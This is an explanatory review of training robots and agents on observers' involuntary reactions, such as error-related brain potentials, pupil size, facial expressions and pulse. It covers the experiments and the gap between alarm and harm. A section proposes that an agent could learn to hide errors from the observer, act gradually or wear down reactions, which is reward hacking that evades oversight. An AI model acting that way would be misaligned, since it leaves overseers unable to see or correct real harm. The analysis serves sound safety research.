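# Training agents on observers' involuntary reactions, and whether they learn to avoid alarm instead of harm

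## How an involuntary reaction becomes a reward

Some machines learn from people's involuntary reactions. While the machine acts, sensors record the brain activity, face, eyes, skin or pulse of a person watching it, called the observer. Software turns the recording into a score that the machine learns to raise. Most of this work comes from robotics and from research on brain-computer interfaces, and much of it uses the brain's response to errors. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of attempts to build that response into machines.

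In a typical case, an observer wearing a cap of electroencephalography (EEG) electrodes watches a robot arm carry a can across a cluttered table. The shortest path takes the gripper very close to a bottle. The arm does not touch it, but the observer expects a crash, and within about half a second the voltage on the scalp changes in a characteristic way. Software detects the change and lowers the score for that movement, and on later attempts the arm stays farther from the bottle.

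Kim (2025) illustrates the method with a scene of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, but the thesis's experiments ran in a simulator and replayed brain recordings from twelve people in an earlier study. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021) tested a similar method with a real robot arm and thirteen people in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*. Eight of them watched the arm steer around a wine glass, and paths too near the glass set off the brain response merely because a collision seemed likely.

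### Agents, policies and proxy rewards

The technique behind such systems is reinforcement learning. The agent is the program that chooses actions, here the software that moves the arm. At each step it receives information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It finds out by trial and error, as Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) explain in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*. What the agent maximizes is usually a discounted sum:

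total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 1, an agent will accept a penalty now if higher rewards follow.

Writing a good reward is hard. Kim's simulated arm, given only a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions, had still not learned to place the can by the end of training. A detailed reward that scores every stretch of the path works better, but an expert has to write a new one for each task. Engineers therefore often use a proxy reward, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with what they want. Kim recommends the brain's error response as a proxy because it arises automatically and does not interrupt the work. But an agent trained on any proxy maximizes the proxy itself, whether or not it still correlates with the real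 aim.

### From the event to the reward

Alarm, the proxy here, is an involuntary reaction of the kind that errors, surprise or threat tend to trigger, whatever its actual cause. Several steps lie between a near miss and a change in the policy, and information can be lost at each.

The observer first has to see the event. In a second experiment by Batzianoulis and colleagues, with pick-and-place tasks, participants corrected the arm about 66% less often when it moved perpendicular to their field of view than when it moved sideways. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that the viewing angle matters. Distraction is better documented. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. During periods when the robot wasn't making an error,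 people looked away in 56% of the interactions and used their phones in 38%.

The observer then has to perceive what they see as an error, and their body has to respond. People differ on how close is too close. In the wine-glass experiment, one participant accepted paths closer to the glass than another did. The same person's response also varies. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews one experiment in which mental arithmetic weakened the brain's error response and another in which boredom did.

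A sensor then measures the reaction, but imperfectly. Scalp electrodes also pick up eye movements, and a camera cannot record a face that a phone is covering.

The decoder is the model that turns the raw recording into an estimate, such as the probability that the observer perceived an error. To build one, researchers filter the signal, cut it into short windows around known events, label each window as error or no error, and train a classifier on the labeled windows. Across the thirteen laboratory studies that Achanccaray and colleagues cover, average detection accuracy ran from 54% to 87.2%. Part of the difficulty is knowing when a response occurs. The decoder in the wine-glass and pick-and-place experiments was right 83% of the time when it received the exact window in which a response should appear, and 70% of the time when it had to monitor the signal continuously. It produced both false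 alarms and missed errors. It gave three similar paths weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35, where 1 means no sign of an error, and it gave 0.84 to a path that the person had corrected.

Finally, the system has to assign the estimate to an action. A robot arm makes many small movements in a second, so a late reaction can lower the score of a harmless movement instead of the one that caused the reaction.

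### The signals

The brain response in the opening case is the error-related potential, or ErrP. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes it as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The observer needs no training to produce it, and decoders have kept their accuracy months after calibration. However, its exact shape is unreliable. Fidêncio and colleagues could not identify a fixed pattern of peaks to expect in each type of task. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that the response is also weaker when a person only monitors a device, as the observer of a learning robot does, than when the person controls it.

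Gaze and pupil size are easier to record, since a camera is enough. Gaze is partly under voluntary control, and it helps only if people look where the designer expects. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) describes a system that moved a task forward when the person's gaze indicated readiness. It worked less than half the time for four of the 17 participants. Glasses and reflected sunlight interfered with the tracker, and three participants rarely looked back at the robot's face.

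The pupil widens with mental effort and arousal. In a comparison with children, *Pupillometry as a Window into Young Children's Sustained Attention* puts the adult peak at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 seconds after a stimulus. *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning* used a later window, 1 to 2 seconds after the outcome, to look for a difference between correct and wrong predictions. Light is the main nuisance. In *Luminance effects on pupil dilation in speech-in-noise recognition*, pupil changes due to a listening task were 10 to 20 times smaller than those due to brightness. Sounds unrelated to the task also widen the pupil, according to *Task-irrelevant stimuli reliably boost phasic pupil-linked arousal*. The experiment in *Task-evoked pupil responses reflect internal belief states* kept the lighting nearly constant, and its main analysis used trials with at least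 7.5 seconds between events, but neither condition holds for a working robot.

Facial expressions are varied and ambiguous. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that some expressions last less than half a second. To test how well people could infer rewards from faces, six of the authors watched recordings of observers' faces beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank three kinds of object by how much each was worth to the observer. One did significantly better than chance.

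Reactions to the coffee robot were similarly ambiguous outside the laboratory. All but one of its 43 errors drew some reaction, but many of the reactions were deliberate, such as talking or stepping in to help. People smiled after 60% of the errors and in 62% of the interactions apart from errors, so smiles were nearly useless for detecting errors. Grimaces appeared only after errors, but followed just 21% of them. The first visible reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. The delay is probably shorter for more serious errors, since *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023) cites an experiment in which people responded faster to more serious robot errors.

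Skin conductance rises briefly when sweat glands become active, which happens under threat and in other kinds of arousal. Electrodes on the fingers or palm can measure the rise. It usually begins a second or more after the event, much later than an ErrP, and successive responses can overlap. Heat and physical movement also affect skin conductance.

Pulse amplitude is the size of the wave that each heartbeat sends through the small vessels of the skin. An optical sensor on a finger records it. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the extremities and the wave shrinks. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) recorded pulse amplitude in four people steering a simulated car through a maze, and they show a stretch in which the wave shrinks before the car hits a wall. This early warning is valuable to a learning agent that would otherwise be penalized only at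 the crash. But the change extends over many heartbeats, so it is hard to tell which turn of the wheel caused it.

### Why engineers prefer reactions to buttons

Poole and Lee call a button press explicit feedback, a social cue such as a frown implicit feedback, and a biological signal such as an ErrP intrinsic feedback. Choosing the better of two stretches of behavior is also explicit feedback. A person who gives explicit feedback has decided to tell the agent something, whereas a brain or pulse response involves no such decision. The person can wait until the outcome is known, consider consequences that are not visible, and approve as well as object.

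The usual argument for using involuntary reactions is that deliberate feedback takes effort. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, call continuous explicit feedback very demanding and tiresome, and an agent may need feedback on thousands of steps. *Evaluating robotic actions* applies the argument to surgeons, whose workload leaves little room for labeling a robot's movements. Other people are physically unable to press a button. Batzianoulis and colleagues designed their system with severe motor disabilities in mind, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses an optical measure of blood flow in the brain so that people can guide an agent without speaking or moving.

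The brain's response begins early, but the decoder needs a stretch of signal before it can classify anything, so speed is a weaker argument for using brain signals than it first appears. Participants in the wine-glass and pick-and-place experiments also held a joystick, which they released when they expected a collision. The decoder detected the ErrP 0.76 seconds after the release on average, so the joystick was faster for people who could use their hands.

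### Why silence counts as approval

Most designs combine the reaction with an ordinary task reward. The general form is

reward = task reward − w × alarm

where alarm is the decoder's output and w is a weight that the designer chooses. This is an alarm reward: it falls as measured alarm rises. The same idea appears in several versions. Kim computes the neural part as 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an ErrP, and then combines it with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use w × (0.5 − p), so that a doubtful reading adds almost nothing. Older systems are cruder. Of the eleven entries in Fidêncio and colleagues' table of ErrP-based learning systems, eight pay the agent +1 whenever the decoder finds no error, and between 0 and −1 when it finds one.

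In all of these versions the alarm term is at its best when the decoder finds nothing. With invented but plausible readings, the 1 − p version gives:

| What the arm does | What the observer does | Decoded p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps well clear of the bottle | Watches | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nearly hits the bottle | Watches and reacts | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Nearly hits the bottle | Looks at a phone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
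| Nearly hits the bottle | Reacts, but the decoder misses it | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The formula doesn't account for whether anyone was looking. A careful movement and an unseen near miss receive the same reward, so the agent can't use the reward to distinguish them. A button has a related problem if the designer treats the absence of a press as approval. The designer can avoid this by adding a second button for "good" and treating silence as missing information, but an ErrP decoder has no equivalent signal for "good."

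Subtracting alarm gives a step without alarm zero reward, while 1 − p and 0.5 − p give it a positive reward. If every attempt lasts equally long, this difference adds the same amount to every policy's total reward and doesn't change how the policies rank. If the agent can influence how long an attempt lasts, the positive versions reward it for continuing without causing alarm, while the subtracting version can make it worthwhile to stop early.

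The simplest way for an agent to avoid provoking a reaction is to do very little, and the task reward is there to prevent this. When McDuff and Kapoor gave the task a low weight, their simulated car barely moved and stayed safe. Such inactivity is easy to notice because the task does not get done.

### Lowering alarm without lowering harm

Harm here means anything the observer would object to if fully informed, whether or not they notice it. The agent is meant to lower alarm by making fewer errors, which also reduces harm. But it could also lower alarm in three ways that leave the harm in place. It could hide its errors, such as by moving carelessly only where a box blocks the observer's view. It could act so gradually that no single step startles anyone. Or it could repeat an alarming action until the observer stops reacting. Psychologists call this decline habituation when it isn't explained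 by tired senses or muscles. An alarm reward is the same for a given drop in alarm, however the agent caused it.

No known published experiment has trained an agent on a live observer's bodily reactions and shown it learning to hide harm, cause it gradually, or wear down the observer's reaction. The reasons to take these strategies seriously come from measurements of how people react, results from agents trained on other kinds of feedback, and inference from the form of the reward. To learn to hide harm, an agent needs actions that change what the observer sees and some information about where the observer is looking. Acting gradually reduces the penalty only if the decoded signal depends more on suddenness than on how bad the result is. Wearing down a reaction requires the same observer over many repetitions and an agent that gives later rewards enough weight to outweigh the early penalties.

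## Agents that have been trained on involuntary reactions

Whether an agent could learn any of these strategies depends on how people's reactions reach it during training. In a live loop, the observer watches the agent as it learns, and each reaction changes what the agent does next. With replayed feedback, a program gives the agent reactions that people had earlier to some other behavior. A learned model falls between the two. Researchers record reactions to many situations, fit a model that predicts the reaction from the situation, and use the model's predictions to reward the agent.

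Agents are rarely trained on a person's reactions as they happen, because reinforcement learning is slow. Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017), in *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, trained a simulated car partly on brain and eye signals. They judged it unreasonable to keep a person in the experiment for the many hours that training took, so they used labels from earlier recordings. Experiments with live reactions have been small, with few possible actions and short sessions.

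### A robot that learned gestures from live brain responses

In a 2017 experiment by Kim and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Bremen, an algorithm controlling a robot arm learned from people's brain responses to the arm's movements as they happened. Participants directed the arm by moving a hand left or right or making a fist, and the algorithm had to learn what each gesture meant. An infrared sensor turned each gesture into four numbers, and the algorithm chose a complete movement to the left, to the right or forward. If the arm moved in a direction the participant had not intended, the participant's brain tended to produce an error-related potential (ErrP). Seven people used a simulated arm and seven used a real one; two people used both.

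The algorithm's only reward came from the brain response. It received 1 when the decoder found no error-related potential (ErrP) and 0 when it did. An ErrP indicates that a movement was wrong but not which movement would have been right. With two options, a robot can switch to the other one, but with three it has to keep trying.

The algorithm was a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that makes one choice, receives one reward and starts again. For each movement it keeps a record of the gestures it has tried the movement with and a record of the reward that followed. It then picks the movement with the highest value of

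expected reward + α × uncertainty

where α sets how readily it tries movements it knows little about. Since a detected error brings a reward of 0, it adds nothing to the reward record and lowers the expected reward only a little. An error that the decoder misses does more damage, because the algorithm credits the wrong movement with a full reward of 1. To make such misses less likely, the researchers had the decoder examine two overlapping stretches of EEG after each movement began. The algorithm received its 1 only if neither contained an ErrP.

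The real arm made an average of 4.9 wrong movements out of 60, and the simulated arm 9.6 out of 90. The simulated arm made errors significantly less often in the second half of the session. Some of this skill came from examples the researchers gave the algorithm before each participant began, three of every gesture with perfect feedback. They also tried one participant without these examples, and the arm still learned.

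The decoder was right about 90% of the time, averaged over correct and wrong movements. That is higher than any of the averages in Achanccaray and colleagues' review, although the studies may not all measure accuracy in the same way. The Bremen decoder was also given the start time of each movement, which was an advantage. For two of the seven people with the real arm, it detected only 50% and 57% of the errors, and these two also saw the most wrong movements. Detection rate correlated strongly with the number of wrong movements (−0.90), but this is based on only seven people, whose numbers of wrong movements differed by at most three.

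For one of these two participants, Kim and colleagues also compared the arm's actual mistakes with the algorithm's running estimate of the reward it had lost. When the decoder missed a mistake, the estimate did not rise, so anyone judging the robot by its rewards would have overrated it. The researchers knew about the missed mistakes only because they had filmed the gestures and movements.

### How missed errors affected learning

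In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) looked at such mistakes more closely, using recordings of live sessions with eight people. The task was similar, but about 30 trials into most sessions a tone signalled the participant to add a fourth gesture, which the arm then had to learn as well. The algorithm started with a few examples in some sessions and none in others. The reward was +1 when the decoder detected no ErrP and −0.25 when it detected one.

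| Average per session | Started with examples | Started with none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong movements, as a share of all trials | 12.6% | 31.8% |
| Missed errors, as a share of all trials | 4.0% | 15.3% |
| Missed errors, as a share of wrong movements | 28.8% | 37.3% |
| False alarms, as a share of all trials | 8.9% | 7.8% |

The number of missed errors correlated with the number of wrong movements, at 0.93 in sessions that started with no examples and 0.72 in the others. These figures exaggerate the harm that misses do, because a decoder can miss an error only after the robot has made one. A session with many errors will usually contain many misses even if the decoder works equally well in every session. The number of correctly detected errors also rose with the number of wrong movements.

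The share of errors that the decoder missed is a fairer measure. It correlated with wrong movements at 0.71 in sessions that started with no examples, but at only 0.21 in the others (not statistically significant). Missed errors therefore seem to matter most before the agent has learned anything.

The direction of cause in this correlation is unclear, because frequent errors may themselves weaken the brain response. The 2017 paper leaves that possibility to future work. Tiredness could also have contributed, since every participant did the sessions with examples first. One participant was too tired to continue after a single session without examples.

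The gesture sensor also introduced errors, misreading about 6% of gestures. If a participant gestures left, the sensor records "right," and the arm moves left, the participant is satisfied and produces no ErrP. The algorithm then receives +1 for answering a "right" gesture by moving left. The decoder has read the participant correctly, but the algorithm learns the wrong rule because it received a different gesture from the one the participant made. If the decoder also makes a mistake on the same trial, the two mistakes cancel and the algorithm receives the correct feedback.

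Kim and colleagues left lapses of attention out of their analysis. Participants reported that they rarely missed a movement, and the researchers considered the task too simple for lapses to matter. That is reasonable in a laboratory session where the arm makes one movement at a time in front of a person who is waiting for it, but not in settings such as the university hallway with the coffee robot, where people often looked away.

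### A live test with facial expressions

Cui and colleagues took a different approach with faces. They first showed 17 people a simple computer game in which a taxi drove around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. It followed routes the researchers had prepared, so it was not learning at this stage. Participants received more money when the taxi scored well, which gave them a reason to care about its score.

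The participants knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi. In several earlier systems, people deliberately used facial expressions to instruct an agent, much as they might press a button.

A neural network then learned to estimate, from a few seconds of facial movement, which of the three events had just happened. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, so the network needed a stretch of video instead of a single moment. Frowns and nods helped distinguish good events from bad ones. But individual expressions looked much the same after a 1-point loss as after a 5-point loss, so they indicated little about how serious a mistake was.

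For the live test, the researchers recruited ten new people. The taxi did not know what the objects were worth. It considered every possible ranking of the three, and updated its belief after each event:

P(ranking | event, face) ∝ P(event | face, ranking) × P(ranking)

A ranking becomes more probable if it makes the event fit the observer's expression. The taxi then drove close to optimally for the ranking that was currently most probable.

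The taxi used frowns as evidence about which objects to avoid, and it was not rewarded for preventing frowns. Misleading expressions could still give it false beliefs about those objects, but it had no direct incentive to hide a crash from the observer.

The taxi did better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended with the most weight on rankings that lead to optimal driving. However, its confidence in such a ranking was high in only three. The test took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the participants were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home without having practiced the game. Cui and colleagues suspect that these conditions made the results worse. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because each person watched a single episode and a random driver is easy to beat.

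The same kind of network also worked to some extent on another task. Fourteen of the original participants watched a real robot sort cans and other objects, and the researchers ranked eight recorded attempts by how positive the viewers' faces were. The agreement with the correct ranking was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random guessing would give. The researchers used the faces to evaluate finished behavior, not to train the robot. The 2026 work on the coffee robot and on gaze, described earlier, also used reactions to detect errors or readiness, not to reward a learning agent.

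### Brain responses collected before training

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce the number of reactions an agent needs. They recorded the EEG of five people as they watched a program play simple games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. In the main game, the player had to reach a target in a 10-by-10 maze. The only task reward came at the end, for winning or losing.

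The paper's baseline method, "full access," penalizes the agent whenever the decoder finds an ErrP, and it uses a reaction to every move made in training. In principle, a person could supply these reactions live, but the training runs must have reused recorded reactions, at least in part. A run used about 2,070 reactions on average, which would take about 52 minutes to collect at the experiment's pace, and each person spent less than 15 minutes on a game. The published results also average ten runs for each person. The paper doesn't describe how the runs reused the recordings.

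The method that Xu and colleagues propose needs about 506 reactions, or 75.56% fewer. Before training begins, a search program generates up to 20 complete attempts at the maze, some good and some bad. A participant watches them, and the decoder labels every move as an error or not. The researchers then fit a model of the participant as a player who usually prefers better moves:

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

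Here s is the position in the maze, a is a move, and π is the probability that the person would choose that move. Q is the value the person appears to place on the move, V makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how consistently the person picks the move with the highest value. The fitting procedure adjusts Q so that moves without an ErrP become likely and moves with one become unlikely. Because the model is probabilistic, a few wrong labels distort it less than they would a reward that copies every label.

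The model then supplies an extra reward for each move. It is roughly the value of the move minus the discounted value of the best move available afterwards, with a correction that smooths out gaps between the positions the person saw. The agent's total reward is

task reward + 3e^(−n/80) × extra reward

where n is the number of games played so far. The weight on the extra reward starts at 3 and falls to about 0.15 after 240 games. The brain responses thus guide the agent early on, when it almost never wins by itself, and later the task reward takes over. This also limits the damage that a misread response can do in the long run.

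Agents with the extra reward learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as agents without it. They also learned faster than agents with full access, despite using about a quarter as many reactions. A decoder trained on a game about catching eggs worked fairly well on the maze, scoring 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The decoder was right 77% of the time when the agent wrongly moved to a new square and 72% of the time when it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most reliably detected errors were wrong moves to a new square. The gap in accuracy is small, and it comes from an analysis that lists twelve people even though the paper describes recruiting five. Still, it fits the concern that a reward based on reactions may penalize harmful inaction less than harmful action.

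Xu and colleagues also tested the claim that giving feedback with buttons is too demanding. Online workers watched an agent in a maze and pressed one key for correct moves and another for wrong ones. After the researchers removed people who labeled fewer than half of the moves, the rest identified 53.4% of the wrong moves when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and 21.6% when it moved every half second. The EEG decoder recognized about 73% of the wrong moves in the maze. This difference supports using brain signals in fast tasks, but anonymous workers at home may have paid less attention than volunteers in a laboratory.

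### Models that predict arousal or interest

In McDuff and Kapoor's experiment, the pulse recordings came from four people who each steered the simulated car for about 20 minutes, and no one watched the agent. A neural network learned to predict the size of the pulse wave, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view through the car's camera. It gave low values, which indicated stress, to views of nearby walls and tight turns.

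The learning agent then drove the car alone, and its reward was

λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse amplitude

The reward depends only on the task when λ = 1 and only on the predicted calm when λ = 0. The researchers tried separate task rewards for driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. A collision ended the episode and set the task reward to −10.

In all three tasks, agents learned faster from a suitable mixture of the two rewards than from either alone, and the predicted pulse also reduced collisions during training. This is probably because the pulse gives early warning of a crash.

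The formula also explains why the car barely moved when the task had little weight. A car that stays still in an open part of the maze can receive a high predicted amplitude at every step, while driving takes it toward the walls and turns that the network associates with stress.

The network's accuracy differed between drivers. The main results use a network trained on one participant, whose pulse it predicted less accurately than anyone else's, though still much better than random prediction. A rough model of arousal can evidently be useful, but these results come from one person's reactions to driving a car, which may differ from the reactions of someone watching a machine drive.

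Shih and colleagues rewarded their agent for a reaction instead of for its absence. Their labels came from an earlier experiment in which people moved through virtual streets and counted objects of one kind, such as grand pianos. A classifier combined their EEG, their pupil size and the time they spent looking at each object to guess which objects interested them. A second program extended these guesses to objects the person had never seen, based on how similar the images were.

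The simulated car followed another car and could speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It received +1 for keeping a distance between 5 and 60 meters and −10 for leaving that range. It also received +3 near an object labeled interesting and −1 near any other object. Since there were three uninteresting objects for every interesting one, the object rewards canceled out unless the car treated the two kinds differently. To imitate the classifier's mistakes, the researchers gave the wrong reward at random, as often as the classifier had been wrong for that person.

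The car learned to slow down near interesting objects, which gave passengers 20% more time to look at them. The car did adapt to personal preferences, but "interest" here mostly meant that the object belonged to a category the person had been told to count. The reward also has the opposite sign from an alarm reward. The agent is rewarded for bringing about situations associated with a reaction, so it has no reason to avoid causing one.

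### Replayed brain recordings and a simulated arm

The simulated robot arm with the can and the bottle is in the replayed group. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes training it to steer past four obstacles, using EEG from twelve people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. Kim's thesis reports the same experiment and numbers, so it adds no independent evidence.

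The researchers compared the agent that received the neural reward, 1 − p, with one that had only the success and collision rewards, and with one that had an additional hand-made reward for staying close to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the results were:

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (higher is better) | Deviation from ideal path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
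| With the neural reward | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| With the hand-made reward | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The agent never completed the task without the neural reward, and completed it in about two out of five attempts with it. Results varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 0.39 around the average of 0.39. The agent did better with the hand-made reward, especially at finding short paths. In a further comparison, the agent learned best when the neural reward had a weight of 0.7, the highest the researchers tried.

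What this shows about human feedback depends on how the program matched old recordings to new actions. The researchers cut the EEG into two-second windows around the moment when the earlier robot's action became visible, and labeled each window as error or no error. During training, a buffer passed "time-aligned" windows to the decoder, but the paper doesn't give the rule for matching a window to each movement of the simulated arm.

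If the program chose recordings without regard to the arm's behavior, the neural reward would have been noise. Because every episode lasted 1,000 steps, that noise would have added the same amount on average for every policy, so it could hardly explain the improvement. More likely, the program chose an error recording when the arm did something the researchers had defined as an error, such as moving too close to an obstacle. In that case, the program's rules rather than a person's judgment determined which movements counted as bad, and the recordings contributed realistic decoding mistakes.

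On that reading, the experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn from a noisy decoder, since the decoder's accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most of the twelve people. It is much weaker evidence that people watching this arm would react in ways that teach it to behave well. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, by Santaniello and colleagues, uses blood flow in the brain and also trains without a live observer.

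### Which failures the experiments could have revealed

Researchers can only notice that an agent has lowered alarm without lowering harm if they measure harm separately from the observer's reaction. Most of these experiments had such a measure: video in Bremen, the hidden score in the taxi game, and recorded collisions in the simulators. But they lacked an agent with both the means and the incentive to hide harm, cause it gradually, or wear down the observer.

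| Experiment | Arrangement | Source of the reactions | Failures it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2017, and Kim and colleagues, 2020 | Live loop | People watching the arm respond to their gestures | A reaction that fades with repetition, but no strategy to make it fade |
| Cui and colleagues, test with ten people | Live loop | People watching the taxi for one episode | None |
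| Xu and colleagues, proposed method | Learned model | People watching prepared attempts at a maze | None |
| McDuff and Kapoor | Learned model | People driving a simulated car themselves | None of the three, but it did reveal inactivity |
| Shih and colleagues | Learned model | People counting objects in an earlier experiment | None |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Replayed | People watching a different robot | None |

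None of the agents could hide an error from a live observer. The Bremen arm had only a few complete movements to choose from, all in plain view, and its algorithm received no information about where the participant was looking. The taxi game showed the whole map on a screen. The simulated arm had a cereal box on its table that could have blocked someone's view, but no live observer was watching.

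A learned model can have blind spots of its own. The pulse network, for instance, received only the view from the car's camera, so a danger outside that view could not lower the predicted amplitude. An agent might learn to exploit such a gap, but that would result from the model's limited input and would be little evidence of how long a person can fail to notice harm.

An agent can act gradually only if it can choose between sudden and slow ways of doing the same thing. The Bremen arm couldn't spread a wrong movement over many small steps, and the players in the maze and taxi games moved one square at a time. The simulated arm and the simulated car had finer control. But the recordings replayed for the arm came from people who never saw how suddenly it moved, and the pulse network rated the scene in front of the car. The car would probably have lost more reward by approaching a wall slowly,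 since the wall would have been in view for longer.

An agent can't weaken a replayed or predicted reaction through repetition, because recordings don't change, and neither does a predictive model that is held fixed during training. The agent could repeat the same near miss thousands of times and receive the same penalty on average. Good results over a long training run with these reactions therefore don't show that a living observer would remain equally sensitive.

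The Bremen participants could have become less responsive over their 60 to 120 trials, which would have increased the number of missed errors. But a contextual bandit optimizes only the immediate reward, so it could have benefited from fading reactions only by accident. The taxi planned ahead, but it met each observer for only one episode and was not trying to reduce their reactions.

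## What alarm measures, and how it differs from harm

The experiments' records of collisions and mistakes can disagree with people's reactions because alarm and harm depend on different things:

alarm = f(what the observer perceives, what they expected, how responsive they are)

harm = g(what happened, what the observer would object to if fully informed)

An agent can change an observer's reaction without changing what happened. Hiding an error changes what the observer perceives, while acting gradually or repeating an action may change what they expect or how strongly they respond.

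Harm in this sense depends on the observer. An injury to a bystander counts only if the observer would object to it, and even a trivial slip counts if the observer would object. No observer is fully informed, so experimenters cannot measure harm directly and instead use proxies such as the number of collisions.

### The four cases

Alarm and harm can combine in four ways, shown here with a robot arm clearing a table:

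| | The observer reacts | The observer does not react |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The arm knocks over a full glass in plain view | The arm cracks a cup behind a cereal box |
| No harm | The arm takes an unfamiliar but safe shortcut, and the observer expects a crash | The arm sets a can down gently in its usual place |

An alarm reward works as intended for the spilled glass and the gently placed can. It also penalizes the safe shortcut, which makes the arm slower or more cautious than it needs to be. An engineer can notice this from the arm's performance, but the cracked cup is harder to notice because it does not lower the reward.

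Harm can occur without alarm, a familiar problem in automation. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) describes how people who supervise automatic systems become less able to detect the systems' errors and take over. It links the problem to the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, although both had several causes.

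A better decoder would not remove the mismatches, because researchers measure its accuracy against their own labels, not against harm. If an observer reacts to 70% of harmful events and the decoder detects 90% of those reactions, the reward falls for only 63% of harmful events.

### Does an ErrP mean that something bad happened?

The name "error-related potential" suggests that the signal marks a mistake, but researchers often use "error" loosely. In *Detecting system errors in virtual reality using EEG through error-related potentials*, Si-Mohammed, Lopes-Dias and colleagues give "an unexpected event" as an example of an error, though an unexpected event can also be good.

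Much of the evidence on this point comes from studies of the feedback-related negativity, a signal closely related to the observer's ErrP. It is a dip in scalp voltage about 250 milliseconds after a person learns how something turned out. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, review studies that trace this dip and the response to one's own mistakes to the same brain region. They also cite an experiment in which the two responses were uncorrelated, so applying findings about the dip to a person watching a robot is an inference.

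According to a theory that Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002, the dip appears when an outcome is worse than expected. If V is the reward a person expected and r is the reward they got, the prediction error is

δ = r − V

and the dip deepens as δ becomes more negative. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* presents this as the common view. In the rival model of Alexander and Brown (2011), the brain responds to any failed prediction, good or bad, so what matters is the size of δ and not its sign. Most experiments cannot separate the two theories because errors are rare in them, which makes the bad outcomes also the unexpected ones, as *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* explains.

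Unexpectedly good outcomes can separate them. There is also a third possibility, that the brain responds when less happens than expected, whether the missing event is welcome or not. The theories predict these responses:

| Unexpected outcome | If the dip marks "worse than expected" | If it marks any surprise | If it marks "less than expected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a prize | Small | Large | Small |
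| Missing a prize | Large | Large | Large |
| Receiving a shock | Large | Large | Small |
| Escaping a shock | Small | Large | Large |

*The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error* (Huang and Yu, 2014) reports the pattern in the last column, using losses instead of shocks. The dip was deeper when people missed a reward than when they won one, and deeper when they escaped a loss than when they suffered one. *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Talmi and colleagues that found the same for pain, with a deeper dip after unexpected relief than after unexpected pain. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the dip reflects surprise. The result fits "less than expected" better, since a pure surprise signal should have been just as large for the unexpected pain.

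Other results do favor surprise. *Event-related potential studies of outcome processing and feedback-guided learning* reports that Oliveira and colleagues found similarly large dips after good and bad feedback when it contradicted people's expectations. In *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses*, feedback from other people produced a deeper dip when it was unexpected, whether it was better or worse than expected. But the dip was also deeper for feedback from people who tended to be negative, so surprise was not the only influence.

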